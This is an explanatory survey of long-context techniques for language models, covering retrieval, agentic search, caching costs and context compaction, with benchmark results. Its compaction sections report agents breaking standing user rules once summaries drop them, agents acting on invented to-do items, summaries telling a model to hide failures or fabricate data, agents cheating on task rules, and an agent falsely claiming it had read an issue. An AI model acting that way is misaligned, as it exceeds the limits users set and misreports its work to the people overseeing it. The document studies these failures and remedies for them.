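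Retrieval typically fails by missing a page the model needs. The search used with the Claude models and GPT-6 Astra put 85 per cent of the correct pages in its top three when the evidence was on one page, but only 70 per cent when it was spread over several. It also did worse on longer documents. Most of the performance these models lost with retrieval was due to pages the search missed.

The Gemini models, by contrast, lost accuracy even when the search had found every page they needed. They often cited the correct page but took the wrong number from it. Tables in financial reports were the hardest material. The nine models in the test averaged 28.9 per cent on them even with the correct pages, so a better search or a longer window would not have fixed these errors. When the researchers added typed copies of the tables, GPT-5.4's score on these questions rose from 27.7 to 68.5 per cent.

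### Several linked facts

Search has more trouble with questions that join distant facts, because the wording of the question may match only one of the facts. *SagaScale* (Du, Hu and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,124 questions about 103 novels, which average more than 250,000 tokens in English and 320,000 in Chinese. A model wrote the questions using online plot summaries, so many of them concern the story as a whole. The researchers removed every question that any of four strong models could answer from memory.

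They compared a single search, which returned three passages of 512 tokens, with an agent that could search up to eight times and with the whole novel in the window. These are the results in per cent for some of the models with million-token windows:

| Model | One search | Up to eight searches | Whole novel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.1 | 60.6 | 79.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 47.1 | 53.6 | 72.5 |
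| GPT-4.1 | 50.7 | 58.1 | 72.1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 48.8 | 50.1 | 49.6 |

With one search, strong and weak models scored about the same, which suggests that the retrieved passages limited them more than their reasoning ability did. When models could search repeatedly, at least one of them answered 73 per cent of the questions that none had answered after a single search. The larger models still did far better with the whole novel, but GPT-4.1 mini gained nothing from it, probably because it could not use such a long input well.

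The search in this test retrieved only three passages, about 1,500 tokens in total, and retrieving more might have narrowed the gap. Scores also depend on the choice of questions. When Zhang and colleagues ran GLM-5.3 as an agent on four collections of questions about books, its score ranged from 43.4 to 91.9 per cent. In the same harness, the score of MEMENTO, the small model they trained to take notes, varied less, from 64.9 to 72.8 per cent.

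Models that read the whole document also make a typical error, overlooking details that are in the context window. In *SagaScale*, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash became less accurate as the novels got longer, while Gemini 2.5 Pro was about equally accurate at every length. Some models even failed to follow a simple instruction about answer format.

A contract clause may depend on a definition elsewhere or on a later amendment. Hany, ElSheraey and colleagues (2026), in *Inject or Navigate?*, compared methods on six agreements totalling 163,000 tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 18 questions about them, and another Claude model judged which of two answers better matched a reference answer. Using embedding search and a second model to re-rank the results made the input about a seventeenth as long as the full text. The answers tied with those from the full text on 16 questions and lost on two,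 both involving clauses that refer to other clauses.

The company behind the test, Syntheia, sells an index designed for that problem. A model first reads a list of every clause, with labels showing which ones define a term or mention money. It selects up to ten, and the program fetches them along with the clauses they refer to. This method tied on all 18 questions. The model that wrote the answer read only about 2,900 tokens, but the model that selected the clauses read a list of nearly 100,000 tokens.

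Syntheia was testing its own product, and ties on all 18 questions are compatible with a true tie rate as low as 81 per cent. In an earlier trial on 15 other questions, the judge could not call a tie and chose the full text 10 times. That margin could be due to chance, but the later ties may have hidden small differences.

The general explanation for such losses in *LongR* (2026) is that passages similar to the question may leave out the context needed to connect them. Its model, trained to pick out evidence while reading the full input, beat both simple and agentic retrieval on a set of long-document questions. However, some of the retrieval baselines ran without step-by-step reasoning, which may account for part of the advantage.

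### Agents that search files, and agents that search an index

Researchers disagree most about the third method. In *Deep Agentic Search for Repository-Level Code Question Answering*, Rafiei Oskooei, Ilci and colleagues (2026) tested two agents on 720 questions about 15 Python projects. One agent searched an index of embeddings and could also open files. The other planned the work and sent a sub-agent to explore the files with commands such as grep. Across four models, the agent with the index answered 65.2 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 46.2 per cent for the delegating agent. It also cost less than half as much per correct answer.

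This is weaker evidence against grep than it looks, because the two agents differed in more than their search tools. Of the delegating agent's failures, 41.8 per cent happened at the hand-off between planner and sub-agent. The sub-agent returned an incomplete or wrong report, and the planner usually wrote a fluent, confident answer from it. The gap also varied by model, from 5.6 points with Gemini 2.5 Flash to 49.6 with Gemini 3 Flash. It shrank on larger codebases, although the index still did better on the largest.

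In *Is Grep All You Need?*, Sen, Kasturi and colleagues (2026) got the opposite result on 116 questions about long chat histories. When search results appeared directly in the agent's context, grep beat embeddings in all ten combinations of model and harness they tried. Many of the answers were dates, counts or preferences that appear word for word in the chats, which suits an exact search. The researchers' own harness also began every question with 15 results from an embedding search, so its grep runs used embeddings too.

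Small changes to the harness changed the scores as much as the search method did. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 93.1 per cent of the questions with grep in the researchers' harness and 76.7 per cent in Claude Code. When the harness wrote search results to a file that the agent had to open, GPT-5.4's score with grep in Codex fell from 93.1 to 55.2 per cent, and embeddings did better than grep in half of the combinations.

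Grep finds nothing unless the agent guesses a word that the text uses. Embedding search can match a paraphrase, but it also returns passages on the same topic that do not contain the answer, and the agent may mistake one of them for the evidence.

*Embeddings vs. Grep* (Xue, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) suggests why benchmarks have favoured embeddings for code. The task was to find the files that a described change would edit, and scores ran from 0 to 1, rising as the correct files ranked nearer the top of the list. On curated descriptions, embeddings led keyword search by 0.121 when both worked on 1,000-character pieces, but by only 0.034 when keyword search indexed whole files. Embeddings kept a larger lead on raw text from developers, which often doesn't contain the rare names used in the code. When a language model first added likely names to the query, keyword search matched or beat embeddings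 in all four sets of Python queries. That may be close to what an agent does when it chooses its own search terms.

Combining the two ranked lists beat either method alone, and the researchers could not find a reliable way to predict from the question which method would do better. Li's team had avoided this problem by letting the model see the retrieved passages before it decided. *Route Before Retrieve* (2026) has the model choose before any search.

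In the agent tests by Xue and colleagues, changing the search tool moved the share of tasks with exactly the right files by no more than about 0.04, while that share ranged from 0.03 to 0.30 across models and setups. *MemoryTax* (2026) also shows that agentic search depends strongly on the model. With the older GPT-4o mini, three coding agents correctly answered 28 to 63 per cent of questions about long conversations, against 74 per cent for the same model reading the full text. In Claude Code, GPT-4o mini almost never opened the conversation file. With Claude Opus 5.5, the agents answered 97 to 99 per cent correctly, against 95 per cent for the full text, although their lead came mostly from questions about photos.

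Long documents usually have headings, which give an agent another way to find its place. In *Robust Hierarchical Structures for Agentic Document Analysis* (2026), a tree of a document's sections made agents more accurate whether they searched with grep or with embeddings. *Beyond Top-K* (2026) distinguishes finding the right file among many from searching one very long document full of tables, where the agent already has the file and needs to move around inside it.

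### A count over the whole text

Suppose a lawyer asks how many of 300 contracts let the customer cancel without giving a reason. A program that retrieves ten passages can show the model at most ten of the contracts, so if 140 qualify, the model can only undercount or guess. Grep can count every contract that contains the phrase "terminate without cause", but it will miss those that have "terminate for convenience". A full read shows the model every clause, but the model then has to judge and tally them all, and models did this kind of work badly in the Oolong tests even when the text fitted in the window.

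To count the contracts that meet some condition, the best approach is probably to give each one to a separate call, store the yes or no answers, and let ordinary code add them up, as recursive language models do. A program can check the count by sampling the answers. The typical mistake with this approach is a wrong answer for one contract, which changes the total by one, whereas retrieval can leave out most of the evidence.

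The ability to run tools can matter a lot when models answer questions about office files. Uniyal, Singh and Nadel (2026), in *Agentic Context Strategies for Multi-Format Document Understanding*, tested six models on Word, Excel and PowerPoint files. The models answered 6 per cent of the questions correctly with retrieval alone and 46 per cent with retrieval and tools. The score for retrieval alone is so low that the retrieved passages must rarely have been enough to answer the questions.

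### A judgement of the whole

No single passage is enough to summarise a novel or judge whether its ending is convincing. Search is little help, because nobody knows which passages to look for until they have read the book.

When books were longer than context windows, models summarised them in pieces in one of two ways. *BookAsSumQA* (2025) describes both, following the benchmark BooookScore (Chang and colleagues, 2024). In hierarchical merging, a model summarises each piece and then merges the summaries, much as OpenAI's 2021 method did. In incremental updating, it keeps a running summary, as early chat programs did. BooookScore compared the two on whole books and found that merging gave more coherent but less detailed summaries. Human readers sometimes preferred the extra detail from updating.

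A further weakness of merging is that a model may invent something in an early summary, and the models that merge it later can't check it against the book. Ou and Lapata (2025), in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, found that merging can amplify such inventions. They tried adding relevant parts of the original text at the merging steps, to replace or correct the lower summaries. In tests with Llama 3.1 models on legal and narrative texts of more than 100,000 tokens, this consistently beat plain merging.

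A full read avoids errors that come from joining pieces, so it is the natural first choice when the book fits in the context window. In Steven Johnson's test, Gemini linked a ticking clock in his preface to a bombing 200 pages later, a connection that joining pieces would probably have lost. But evidence from long inputs suggests that a model may give a smooth account of the book that relies too heavily on some parts, and someone who hasn't read the book would not notice.

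### What a question costs

An 800,000-token document nearly fills the context window. At Claude Fable 5.2's price of $8 per million input tokens, reading it whole costs $6.40 per question. If a search picks out 10,000 tokens, the same question costs $0.08. *The Token Tax of Epistemic Accuracy* (2026) measured a similar gap on a smaller scale. A full read averaged about 248,000 tokens and $0.118 per question, while embedding search averaged about 8,400 tokens and $0.0045.

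Prompt caching narrows the cost gap when questions come close together. Writing the document to the cache costs $8.00, and reading it back for each later question costs $0.16. The cost of using an agent falls in between. If it opens ten passages of 5,000 tokens, one per call, writing them to the cache costs $0.50 and rereading the earlier ones costs about $0.05.

| Method | One question | 100 questions in one sitting | 100 questions, a day apart |
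|---|---|---|---|
| Whole document, no cache | $6.40 | $640 | $640 |
| Whole document, cached | $8.00 | $23.84 | $800 |
| Agent that opens ten passages | $0.55 | $54.50 | $54.50 |
| Search that returns 10,000 tokens | $0.08 | $8.00 | $8.00 |

These figures exclude the cost of replies, of building an index and of the agent's own instructions. The cached document becomes cheaper than the agent from the 21st question in a sitting. It never becomes cheaper than the search, because each question costs $0.16 with the cached document and $0.08 with the search.

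Hany and colleagues derived a rule for this comparison. Once the cache is warm, reading the whole document is cheaper when

document length < retrieved length × (price of new input ÷ price of cached input).

At the prices they paid, new input cost ten times as much as cached input, so a search that returned 10,000 tokens was cheaper than rereading any cached text longer than 100,000 tokens. On Fable 5.2 the ratio is 40, which raises the boundary to 400,000 tokens. GPT-6 Astra's surcharge on long requests lowers the boundary. Rereading 800,000 cached tokens on that model costs $1.60, compared with $0.10 for 10,000 new ones.

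The rule applies only if questions arrive before the cache expires. A lawyer who asks three questions today and two tomorrow pays to write the document to the cache on both days. Speed can also matter more than price, and a user may prefer a search that returns in seconds to a slightly better answer that takes several minutes.

Hard questions can make agents expensive as well. In *TreasuryQA Bench* (2026), agents had to answer questions from an archive of scanned financial records. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 64.8 per cent of its attempts, and a typical attempt cost $1.56 and used 24 tool calls. Gemini 4 Argon passed 60 per cent, and a typical attempt cost $2.45 and took about 17 minutes, three times as long as Claude's. An archive like that may be too large for any context window, so the alternative to an agent is a simpler search.

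Preparing a document in advance is worthwhile only if people ask enough questions about it. *An Empirical Study of VLM Pipelines for Long-Document QA* (2026) compared an agent that navigates by a catalogue of each document's layout with a system that has a model summarise every page first. The summaries took about 43 model calls per document, or 5.3 per question. Ordinary layout software produced the catalogue without any model calls, and the agent that used it needed a median of two tool calls.

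Estimates of the break-even point vary widely. In *Beyond the Context Window* (2026), a store of facts extracted from conversations becomes cheaper than a cached full history after 9 to 13 turns. In *MemoryTax*, it would have taken 372 to 596 questions to recover the cost of the facts that Mem0, a commercial system, extracted from a conversation, but the benchmark has only 152. The difference probably comes mostly from how much work each system gives the model that extracts the facts.

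### Documents that change, access rights and sources

A codebase may change many times a day. An agent that searches the live files needs no update, and an index needs new embeddings only for the passages that changed. A cached document costs more to update because the model has to reread everything after the edit. In the 800,000-token example, a correction at the start costs $8.00 and one three quarters of the way through costs $2.00. Putting the documents that change most often at the end therefore reduces the cost. With merged summaries, the model has to rewrite every summary that draws on the changed piece.

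Contracts usually change by amendment, which leaves the old clause in place. A search for the repayment date can therefore return the original clause, which matches the query perfectly but is out of date. Hany and colleagues instructed their models to let a later amendment override the original, and to fetch both when they covered the same subject. The collection also has to be complete. In one of their trial runs, 11 of 15 questions had no answer in the documents because the sample included amendments without the agreements they amended. Both methods reported finding nothing, and the judge recorded ties.

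Access rights are easier to enforce with methods that choose text for each question. Du includes privacy, deletion requests and company policy among the goals a memory system must balance against usefulness. A retrieval program can check what a user may see before any passage reaches the model, and an agent can run with that user's own file permissions. A program that loads everything needs a separate bundle, and a separate cache, for each group of people with different rights. Merged summaries are the hardest case, because a sentence may draw on a document that some readers are not allowed to open.

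Retrieval also makes sources easier to cite, because the program can record which passages it supplied. When a model reads the whole document, it has to name the page itself, though a program can then check that a quotation appears there. Neither kind of citation proves that the answer is correct. The Gemini models cited the right page but copied the wrong number, so anyone relying on a figure still has to check the page.

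## What is lost when a conversation is compacted

A document stays on disk after a program has read parts of it, so a later search can still find a clause that an earlier one missed. An agent that compacts its history usually continues from the summary alone. It writes that summary without knowing what it will need next, and because later summaries build on earlier ones, a detail left out of one is also missing from those that follow.

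Many harnesses save the full record, and *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) estimates the cost of rereading it to write a new summary for every question. The estimate assumes a history of 800,000 tokens and a summary of 100,000 tokens. On Claude Fable 5, reading the history costs $8 and writing the summary costs $5, and at 65 tokens a second the writing takes about 26 minutes. A summary that long is unusual. A 5,000-token summary, as in the payment example, would bring the cost to $8.25 and the writing time to little more than a minute, and a warm cache would remove most of the $8. But an agent that can afford to reread its whole history for every question could answer from it directly, and once the history outgrows the window, no single call can read it.

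### Deleting and rewriting

Tirmazi and colleagues describe compaction as two games against an opponent who picks the question. In both, the history is a set of items, such as file names, error messages and decisions, and the agent has a fixed budget for what it keeps. In the selection game, it keeps some items and deletes the rest, as truncation and tool-result clearing do. In the generation game, it can write any text that fits the budget, and a later call has to answer from that text. Codex's readable summaries are an example of generation, and Claude Code combines selection and generation. The opponent chooses the question without seeing what the agent kept, and a score from 0 to 1 measures how well the kept material answers it.

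The generation game is the same as a computer science problem called one-way communication. Alice holds some data and Bob holds a question about it. Alice sends Bob a single message without knowing his question, and Bob answers from the message. The one-way communication complexity is the length of the shortest message that keeps Bob's error rate at or below a chosen level. Tirmazi and colleagues prove that this length equals the smallest budget at which a summary can achieve the same error rate. The call that writes the summary corresponds to Alice and the call that reads it corresponds to Bob, so any method for one problem also works for the other, with the same length and the same errors.

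Known results about Alice and Bob therefore apply to summaries. Suppose an agent lists the packages that a project depends on, and someone later asks whether any of them has a known security flaw. If the question can name any package, a summary that always allows a correct answer must grow in proportion to the list. This minimum applies however capable the model is. Even when a short summary would be enough in theory, a language model may be unable to write or read it.

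In theory, rewriting a history can take less space than deleting parts of it. Suppose a history contains any number of n possible items, each of which takes log₂ n bits to name, and the compacted version must show which items were present. A rewritten version can use one bit for each possible item, so it needs n bits. A method that can only keep or delete items needs n log₂ n bits in the worst case, when every item is present. With 1,024 possible items, that is 1,024 bits for rewriting and 10,240 for deleting. The ratio grows only with the logarithm of n, and the proof covers one artificial question that allows no errors.

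### A list of 15,000 web addresses

To see how close a real system comes to the minimum, Tirmazi and colleagues tested Anthropic's compaction service with Claude Opus 4.8. The history was a list of 15,000 web addresses, about 500,000 tokens. In the instructions, they told the model that later questions would only be about whether a given address had been on the list, and let it use any format. After compaction, they asked 200 such questions, half of them about addresses that had been on the list. They ran the test three times with different samples.

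The model got 50.5, 53.5 and 55.5 per cent of the questions wrong, which is no better than guessing. With the whole list in its window, it got 2 per cent wrong.

The researchers compared this with a Bloom filter. A Bloom filter is a row of bits, all 0 at first, and adding an item sets a few of them to 1 at positions computed from the item. If any of an item's positions holds a 0, the item was never added, and if all of them hold a 1, it probably was. A filter the size of the model's summaries would have been wrong about a third of the time. That is poor too, because the summaries came to only about 14,000 bits, or 1,800 characters, which is less than one bit per address. In them, the model described the kinds of address on the list, such as fake PayPal pages and sites about hockey in Montreal, and wrote that it could not store the list.

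This result is weak evidence of how often compaction spoils ordinary work. The list was easy in one way, because web addresses share domains and path patterns that a summary could use. But each of the 15,000 entries was equally likely to come up, whereas in ordinary work the next question is often about the current task. Tirmazi and colleagues tested one service, one model and one kind of question, and did not settle whether a model could use a Bloom filter placed in its window. Still, agents do face such questions, such as whether they have already checked a file or whether a codebase still calls an old function. The sensible response is to keep such lists in a file and let a program search them.

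### Facts and project decisions

In *Facts as First-Class Objects*, Zahn and Chana (2026) gave 2,000 made-up facts about drugs to Claude Sonnet 4.5, had it condense them from 111,000 characters to about 3,000, and then asked it about 20 of them. It answered 40 per cent correctly and replied that it did not know the rest.

The 60 per cent loss is probably too low. If the summary really held 40 per cent of the facts, it had fewer than four characters for each. When Zahn and Chana repeated the experiment at several lengths, the same model did much worse:

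| Length of the summary | Sonnet 4.5 | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | 100% | 100% | 95% | 100% |
| One half | 25% | 10% | 80% | 0% |
| One fifth | 0% | 20% | 45% | 20% |
| One tenth | 0% | 5% | 15% | 0% |
| One twentieth | 0% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

The scores move in steps of five points, which suggests about 20 questions each, so small differences are not meaningful. Zahn and Chana conclude that the loss is a property of summaries, not of any one model. That seems right for the shortest summaries. But a summary half as long as the original has room for nearly half the facts word for word. Three of the four models kept a quarter or less and Opus kept 80 per cent, so part of the loss comes from how a model summarises.

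Project decisions lasted longer. Zahn and Chana scattered 20 of them through a conversation of 88 turns, each mentioned once and each different from the usual choice. For example, the client had vetoed Redis after an incident, and the program had to retry a failed request seven times instead of three. They then simulated a long project by repeatedly adding more work and summarising again. After one round of summarising, 91 per cent of the decisions survived, after two 62 per cent, and after three 46 per cent. The model did not report that anything was missing and went back to the usual choices, which look reasonable to anyone who doesn't remember the decisions.

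### Why test scores hide the loss

Both experiments used invented material and simulated compaction. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) ran agents on long tasks in OpenCode and compared five ways of compacting. Changing the compaction threshold between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens made no measurable difference for Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4. The older GPT-5.3-Codex did worse at the lowest threshold. On PaperBench, where agents reproduce published machine-learning research, it scored 0.38 at 160,000 tokens and about 0.60 from 260,000 upwards.

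No method beat a plain summary written by the model itself. Opus 4.6 did not perform measurably worse when Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the summaries, which supports the suggestion that a cheaper model can write them. With GPT-5.4, however, the PaperBench score fell from 0.59 to 0.43.

The summaries increasingly omitted the task rules. ProgramBench tasks forbid using the internet, copying the original program and deriving the new version from it. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of these three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, although the summarising instructions asked for constraints to be kept. Opus 4.6 omitted about half a rule per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex nearly all three. The agents that cheated had begun before their first compaction, so these results do not show that compaction caused cheating.

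Salle and colleagues also examined 269 instructions that programmers had given Claude Code before a compaction, taken from 44 recorded sessions. The next summary kept 81 per cent of them. It lost 6 per cent of the requirements for what to build, but 36 per cent of the instructions on how to work and 37 per cent of those on what to leave alone. An agent can often recover a lost requirement by rereading the code it has written, but an instruction such as "don't touch the billing module" produces no code to reread.

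Most benchmarks are a poor guide to what compaction loses, because their goal is stated once and stays fixed, the agent can keep its work on disk, and no user changes the request partway through.

### A standing instruction

Compaction can drop a rule that the agent still needs to follow. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) describes a scenario in which a user's standing instructions forbid an agent to email anyone outside the company. When asked to send a draft contract to an outside lawyer, the agent refuses. As the agent continues working, the harness compacts the history into a summary that records the state of the task but not the rule. When asked again to send the contract, the agent sends it.

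Chen tested seven models on nine rules of this kind. No model broke a rule while it was in the window. After one compaction, the models broke the rule 30 per cent of the time, ranging from never for GLM-5.1 to 59 per cent for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K2.5. In a sample of 81 compacted sessions, agents broke the rule in 40 per cent of the 63 where the summary had dropped it and in none of the 18 where the summary had kept it. GLM-5.1 also broke the rule 60 per cent of the time when Chen edited it out of the summary, and never when Chen put it back. This is strong evidence that the loss of the rule, rather than the length of the conversation, caused the violations.

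Violations of company rules, such as a $100 spending limit, rose by 50 points, compared with 6 points for general norms, such as not revealing a customer's social security number. Models tend to respect these norms without being told.

The 30 per cent figure comes from very short summaries. When Chen cut the limit from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88 to 23 per cent. Today's coding agents can write summaries thousands of tokens long, so a single compaction is probably less harmful in practice. Repeated compaction does more harm, and violations reached 78 per cent after four rounds.

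### Instructions that nobody gave

A summary can also add things that were not in the conversation. Most agents' summarising instructions ask for next steps as well as a record, so the model has to decide what remains to be done. In *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, Min and Chen (2026) checked 667 summaries written with the instructions of OpenClaw, an open-source agent. They found no source in the tool results or an earlier summary for 3 per cent of the exact names and numbers and 68 per cent of the to-do items. Those shares are upper limits on how much the model added, partly because the check did not count the user's request as a source.

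In one task, the user wanted to send a friend the film titles the friend had asked for. The summary reduced this to a to-do item to send the list of films, so the agent sent every title in the note. Min and Chen traced 35 failed runs and found that 29 failed on an action that carried out a specific entry in a summary. Deleting unsourced entries from the summary after each compaction raised the share of tasks that agents solved in all three attempts by 2.1 to 8.9 per cent.

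Invented permissions and prohibitions are rarer. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) reports them in a small share of agents' own summaries, but one of its planned tests did not replicate the effect on new tasks. It also cites OpenAI's finding that, during training, 2.15 per cent of one model's summaries and 0.27 per cent of another's contained instructions to hide failures or make up missing data. OpenAI later lowered the rate.

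### Putting the rules back

The remedy with the least overhead is to keep rules out of the summary. Chen had the harness store each rule separately and insert it word for word after every compaction. This took about 47 tokens and brought violations back to zero for all seven models. The agents still completed 99 per cent of the permitted requests, so the reminder did not make them overcautious. Rules in the system message, which holds the developer's fixed instructions, did not need reinserting because the harness never summarised that message. Claude Code protects its main instruction file in much the same way, by reloading it from disk.

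The method protects only what someone has recognised as a rule and can quote. Many of the instructions in Salle and colleagues' sessions were remarks made during the work, and a user who says "leave the tests for now" rarely thinks to add it to a file. Zahn and Chana suggest that a model extract facts and decisions as they come up and store each in a database under its subject and attribute. Lookups were always right when the question was worded normally, but one in five failed when the wording was unusual. The store also holds only what the model selected.

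Saving the entire history to a file avoids having to choose what to keep, but it did not help in Salle and colleagues' tests. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same with and without the file, and GPT-5.3-Codex scored worse with it. An agent has to detect that something may be missing before it searches the file.

### Removing finished work without a summary

The agent in *Beyond Compaction* (Semenov and Dorofeev, 2026) works without the summarising call. It marks where each stretch of work begins and ends, and labels it as exploration, such as reading files, or action, such as editing them. When it finishes an exploration, it writes a short description of what it learned. For each action, it names the explorations it relied on.

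Once the history exceeds a limit, 80,000 tokens in the main tests, an ordinary program removes material in a fixed order. It removes finished actions first, starting with the oldest, because their results are already on disk. It can remove an exploration only after removing every action that relied on it. Within each action or exploration, the program removes large search results first, then file contents and command output, and finally the rest. In an exploration, it removes the model's reasoning before any of these. It never removes the user's messages, so standing instructions survive. If the history is still too long after the program has removed everything it is allowed to, it reports the problem.

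One agent worked through all 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line jobs, in a single session that processed over 80 million tokens. Averaged over five runs, it solved 68.25 per cent, against 68.40 per cent for agents that started afresh on each task. The tasks were independent, so the agent lost nothing by forgetting earlier ones, and the test shows mainly that leftover context from earlier tasks did no harm.

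Semenov and Dorofeev tested memory by giving agents ten tasks in three real codebases, where later tasks built on earlier ones. They ran each sequence once with their method, structured removal, and once with ordinary compaction. Structured removal cost 23 per cent less, but one run of each is too few to establish the saving. In the Linux kernel tasks, the agent using compaction had to search again for details of its own first task, which the other agent still had in its window. Both agents completed nine of the ten tasks and struggled with the last, a test in an emulator, where the agent using structured removal got stuck in a loop and needed a person's help.

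The method depends on correct labels, and if a link is missing, the agent can lose something it still needs. Deleting text from the middle of the history also invalidates the prompt cache more often than an occasional summary does. With a limit of 50,000 tokens, the cost fell to as little as a third of the cost with limits above 120,000, but tasks took up to twice as long because the agent kept rereading files it had lost.

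### Choosing old messages after the request arrives

The minimum summary lengths in *Context Compaction Theory* apply because the summary is written before the question is asked. ReCAP, the program Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026) present in *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents*, instead keeps every old message in storage and selects which to show the model only when the user's next request arrives.

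While the agent works, the program records how much attention the model gives each earlier message and which earlier messages each one draws on. When a request comes in, the program ranks the old messages by past attention and by the names they share with the request, such as those of files or functions, giving rare names more weight. It fills about a tenth of the original length with the best matches and adds the messages they relied on. It always keeps the user's messages and the latest edit to each file, even if they exceed the limit. None of this needs a model call, and errors do not build up because each selection starts from the full record. On one set of coding tasks, the program restored at least one message it had previously left out for 70 per cent of new requests.

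Yang and colleagues tested two fairly small open models on SWE-Together, where a simulated user steers the agent through changes to real codebases, and on coding tasks from Lost-in-Conversation, where the user reveals the requirements bit by bit. Scores are out of 100:

| Test and model | Full history | Summary | Chosen by request |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Together, Qwen3-Coder-30B | 24.4 | 28.7 | 28.5 |
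| SWE-Together, gpt-oss-20b | 8.2 | 8.1 | 9.0 |
| Lost-in-Conversation, Qwen3-Coder-30B | 65.6 | 75.4 | 85.4 |
| Lost-in-Conversation, gpt-oss-20b | 26.4 | 36.8 | 67.6 |

On real codebases, choosing what to keep based on the request was about as good as a summary. Its main advantage was speed, cutting the delay before the agent could resume by an estimated 95 per cent, but with Qwen3-Coder it kept nearly three times as many tokens as the summary did. The large gains on Lost-in-Conversation come from histories of only about 1,000 tokens, so they are unrelated to a full window. A version that ignored attention and relied on the user's messages and matching names still scored 76.6 with Qwen3-Coder, slightly above the summary. Much of the benefit may therefore come from keeping the user's words and dropping the model's earlier attempts.

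Companies that sell closed models do not reveal their models' attention scores, but a small open model that reread the same text supplied an equally good substitute. A harder limit is that the choice of text stays fixed until the user's next message. If an agent needs something else halfway through a long job, it has to search for it or do without.

Yang and colleagues describe two compaction failures in a version of the program that did not protect the user's messages and latest edits. In one session, the program dropped a 9,116-character task description but kept the agent's 215-character introduction. The agent claimed to have read the issue, invented a different bug, spent about twenty steps looking for files that did not exist and submitted an unrelated change. In the other, the agent found its own repair in the code and concluded that someone else had already fixed the problem. Both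 agents could have recovered the facts with their ordinary tools, but they had no sign that anything was missing.

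## Whether conversations and tasks outgrow the window

An agent needs compaction only when its work takes more tokens than its window can hold. If its longest job took 300,000 tokens, a million-token window would hold all of it, and the quality of summaries would hardly matter. Whether windows can outgrow the work depends on how many tokens an hour of work produces, which varies more than a hundredfold with how a program records the work.

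### Tokens per hour of work

Epoch AI estimates that a million tokens hold half an hour of screen recording, assuming two screenshots a second at about 250 tokens each. At that rate of 500 tokens a second, ten million tokens hold just over five and a half hours. Epoch AI estimates that ten billion tokens would hold eight months of continuous recording, or nearly 700 eight-hour days. Screens full of text may need more tokens per image, which would shorten all these times.

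Text takes up much less space than screen recording. Epoch AI imagines a person who reads 30,000 tokens a day, about three research papers, and thinks for six hours at the speed of speech, 125 words a minute. That much thinking is 45,000 words, or 60,000 tokens. Epoch AI rounds the total up to 100,000 tokens a day, or about 35 million a year with no days off. A million-token window would hold ten days of this reading and thinking, which fits Dario Amodei's remark that a million tokens can be days of human learning. Six hours of screen recording would take up as much space as more than 100 days of it.

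Agents can fill a window faster than Epoch AI's hypothetical reader could. In the 200-call session used earlier to compare prices, each call added 5,000 tokens. If the agent made a call every 30 seconds, it would fill a million-token window in 100 minutes and accumulate nearly five million tokens in eight hours.

Some measured runs are much shorter. In *LongMemEval-V2*, Wu, Ji and colleagues (2026) recorded agents doing jobs on websites such as an online shop, a forum and an office help desk. *What Is This Memory Useful For?* (2026) reports a median of 103,886 tokens for these runs, so nine runs of that length would fit in a million-token window. A set of 100 runs totals about 25 million tokens, an average of 250,000 each, so some runs must be far longer than the median, unless the two counts treat screenshots differently.

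Anthropic describes Claude Fable 5 as working across millions of tokens, which implies that the longest jobs already exceed the window. Companies publish few token counts for real sessions, so it is hard to compare how fast jobs and windows are growing. The available figures suggest that many ordinary jobs now fit easily and that the longest would not fit even if windows doubled.

### How many compactions a larger window saves

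Suppose a harness compacts the history whenever it reaches W tokens and leaves S tokens behind. A task that adds T tokens in total, where T is at least W, then needs

1 + ⌊(T − W) / (W − S)⌋

compactions, where the half-brackets mean rounding down. The first compaction comes after W tokens. The history then starts again at S, so each later one comes after another W − S. A task shorter than W needs none. With S at 20,000 tokens, the formula gives these counts:

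| Length of the task | Compacting at 200,000 | Compacting at 1 million | Compacting at 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 tokens | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 500,000 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 million | 11 | 2 | 0 |
| 20 million | 111 | 20 | 2 |

A 500,000-token task needs no compaction in the million-token window. On very long tasks, the larger window makes compaction about 5.4 times rarer, since each round has room for 980,000 new tokens instead of 180,000. This can improve accuracy considerably, because in Zahn and Chana's simulated project each round of summarising lost more of the decisions. A task compacted twice should therefore keep far more of them than one compacted eleven times. After 20 rounds, little might remain except what the harness had stored elsewhere.

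Reported falls in compaction differ from the formula in both directions. One Anthropic customer saw 15 per cent fewer compactions with the million-token window, whereas by the formula a move from 200,000 tokens to a million should cut them by about 80 per cent on long tasks. The customer did not give its old and new thresholds, and may have raised the threshold only a little. Its users may also have loaded more files because the window was larger.

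In November 2026 Google doubled the context windows in Antigravity, its coding agent, and compactions per user turn fell by a factor of 3.5. For very long tasks with short summaries, the formula predicts a fall by a factor of a little over two. The fall was probably larger because many sessions that used to compact once now end before they reach the limit, though it could also be because Antigravity keeps much of the history each time it compacts.

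The formula also treats the length of the task as fixed, but a larger window can change that length. One of Anthropic's customers found that its agent used fewer tokens overall with a larger window. People may also give an agent longer jobs once it can handle them, which would use up some of the gain.

### What ChatGPT and Claude carry into the next chat

ChatGPT and Claude both carry information from one chat to the next, and neither does so by loading a user's whole record.

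OpenAI dates the launch of ChatGPT's memory to April 2024, two months after it first tested the feature. The model saved a note when a user gave a strong cue, such as asking it to remember a trip, but these notes often went out of date. In April 2025 OpenAI added "dreaming", a background process that reviews past chats and writes memories without being asked. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, from June 2026, introduced a version that no longer depends on the saved notes and is designed to work for hundreds of millions of users over several years. OpenAI released this version first to paying customers in the United States.

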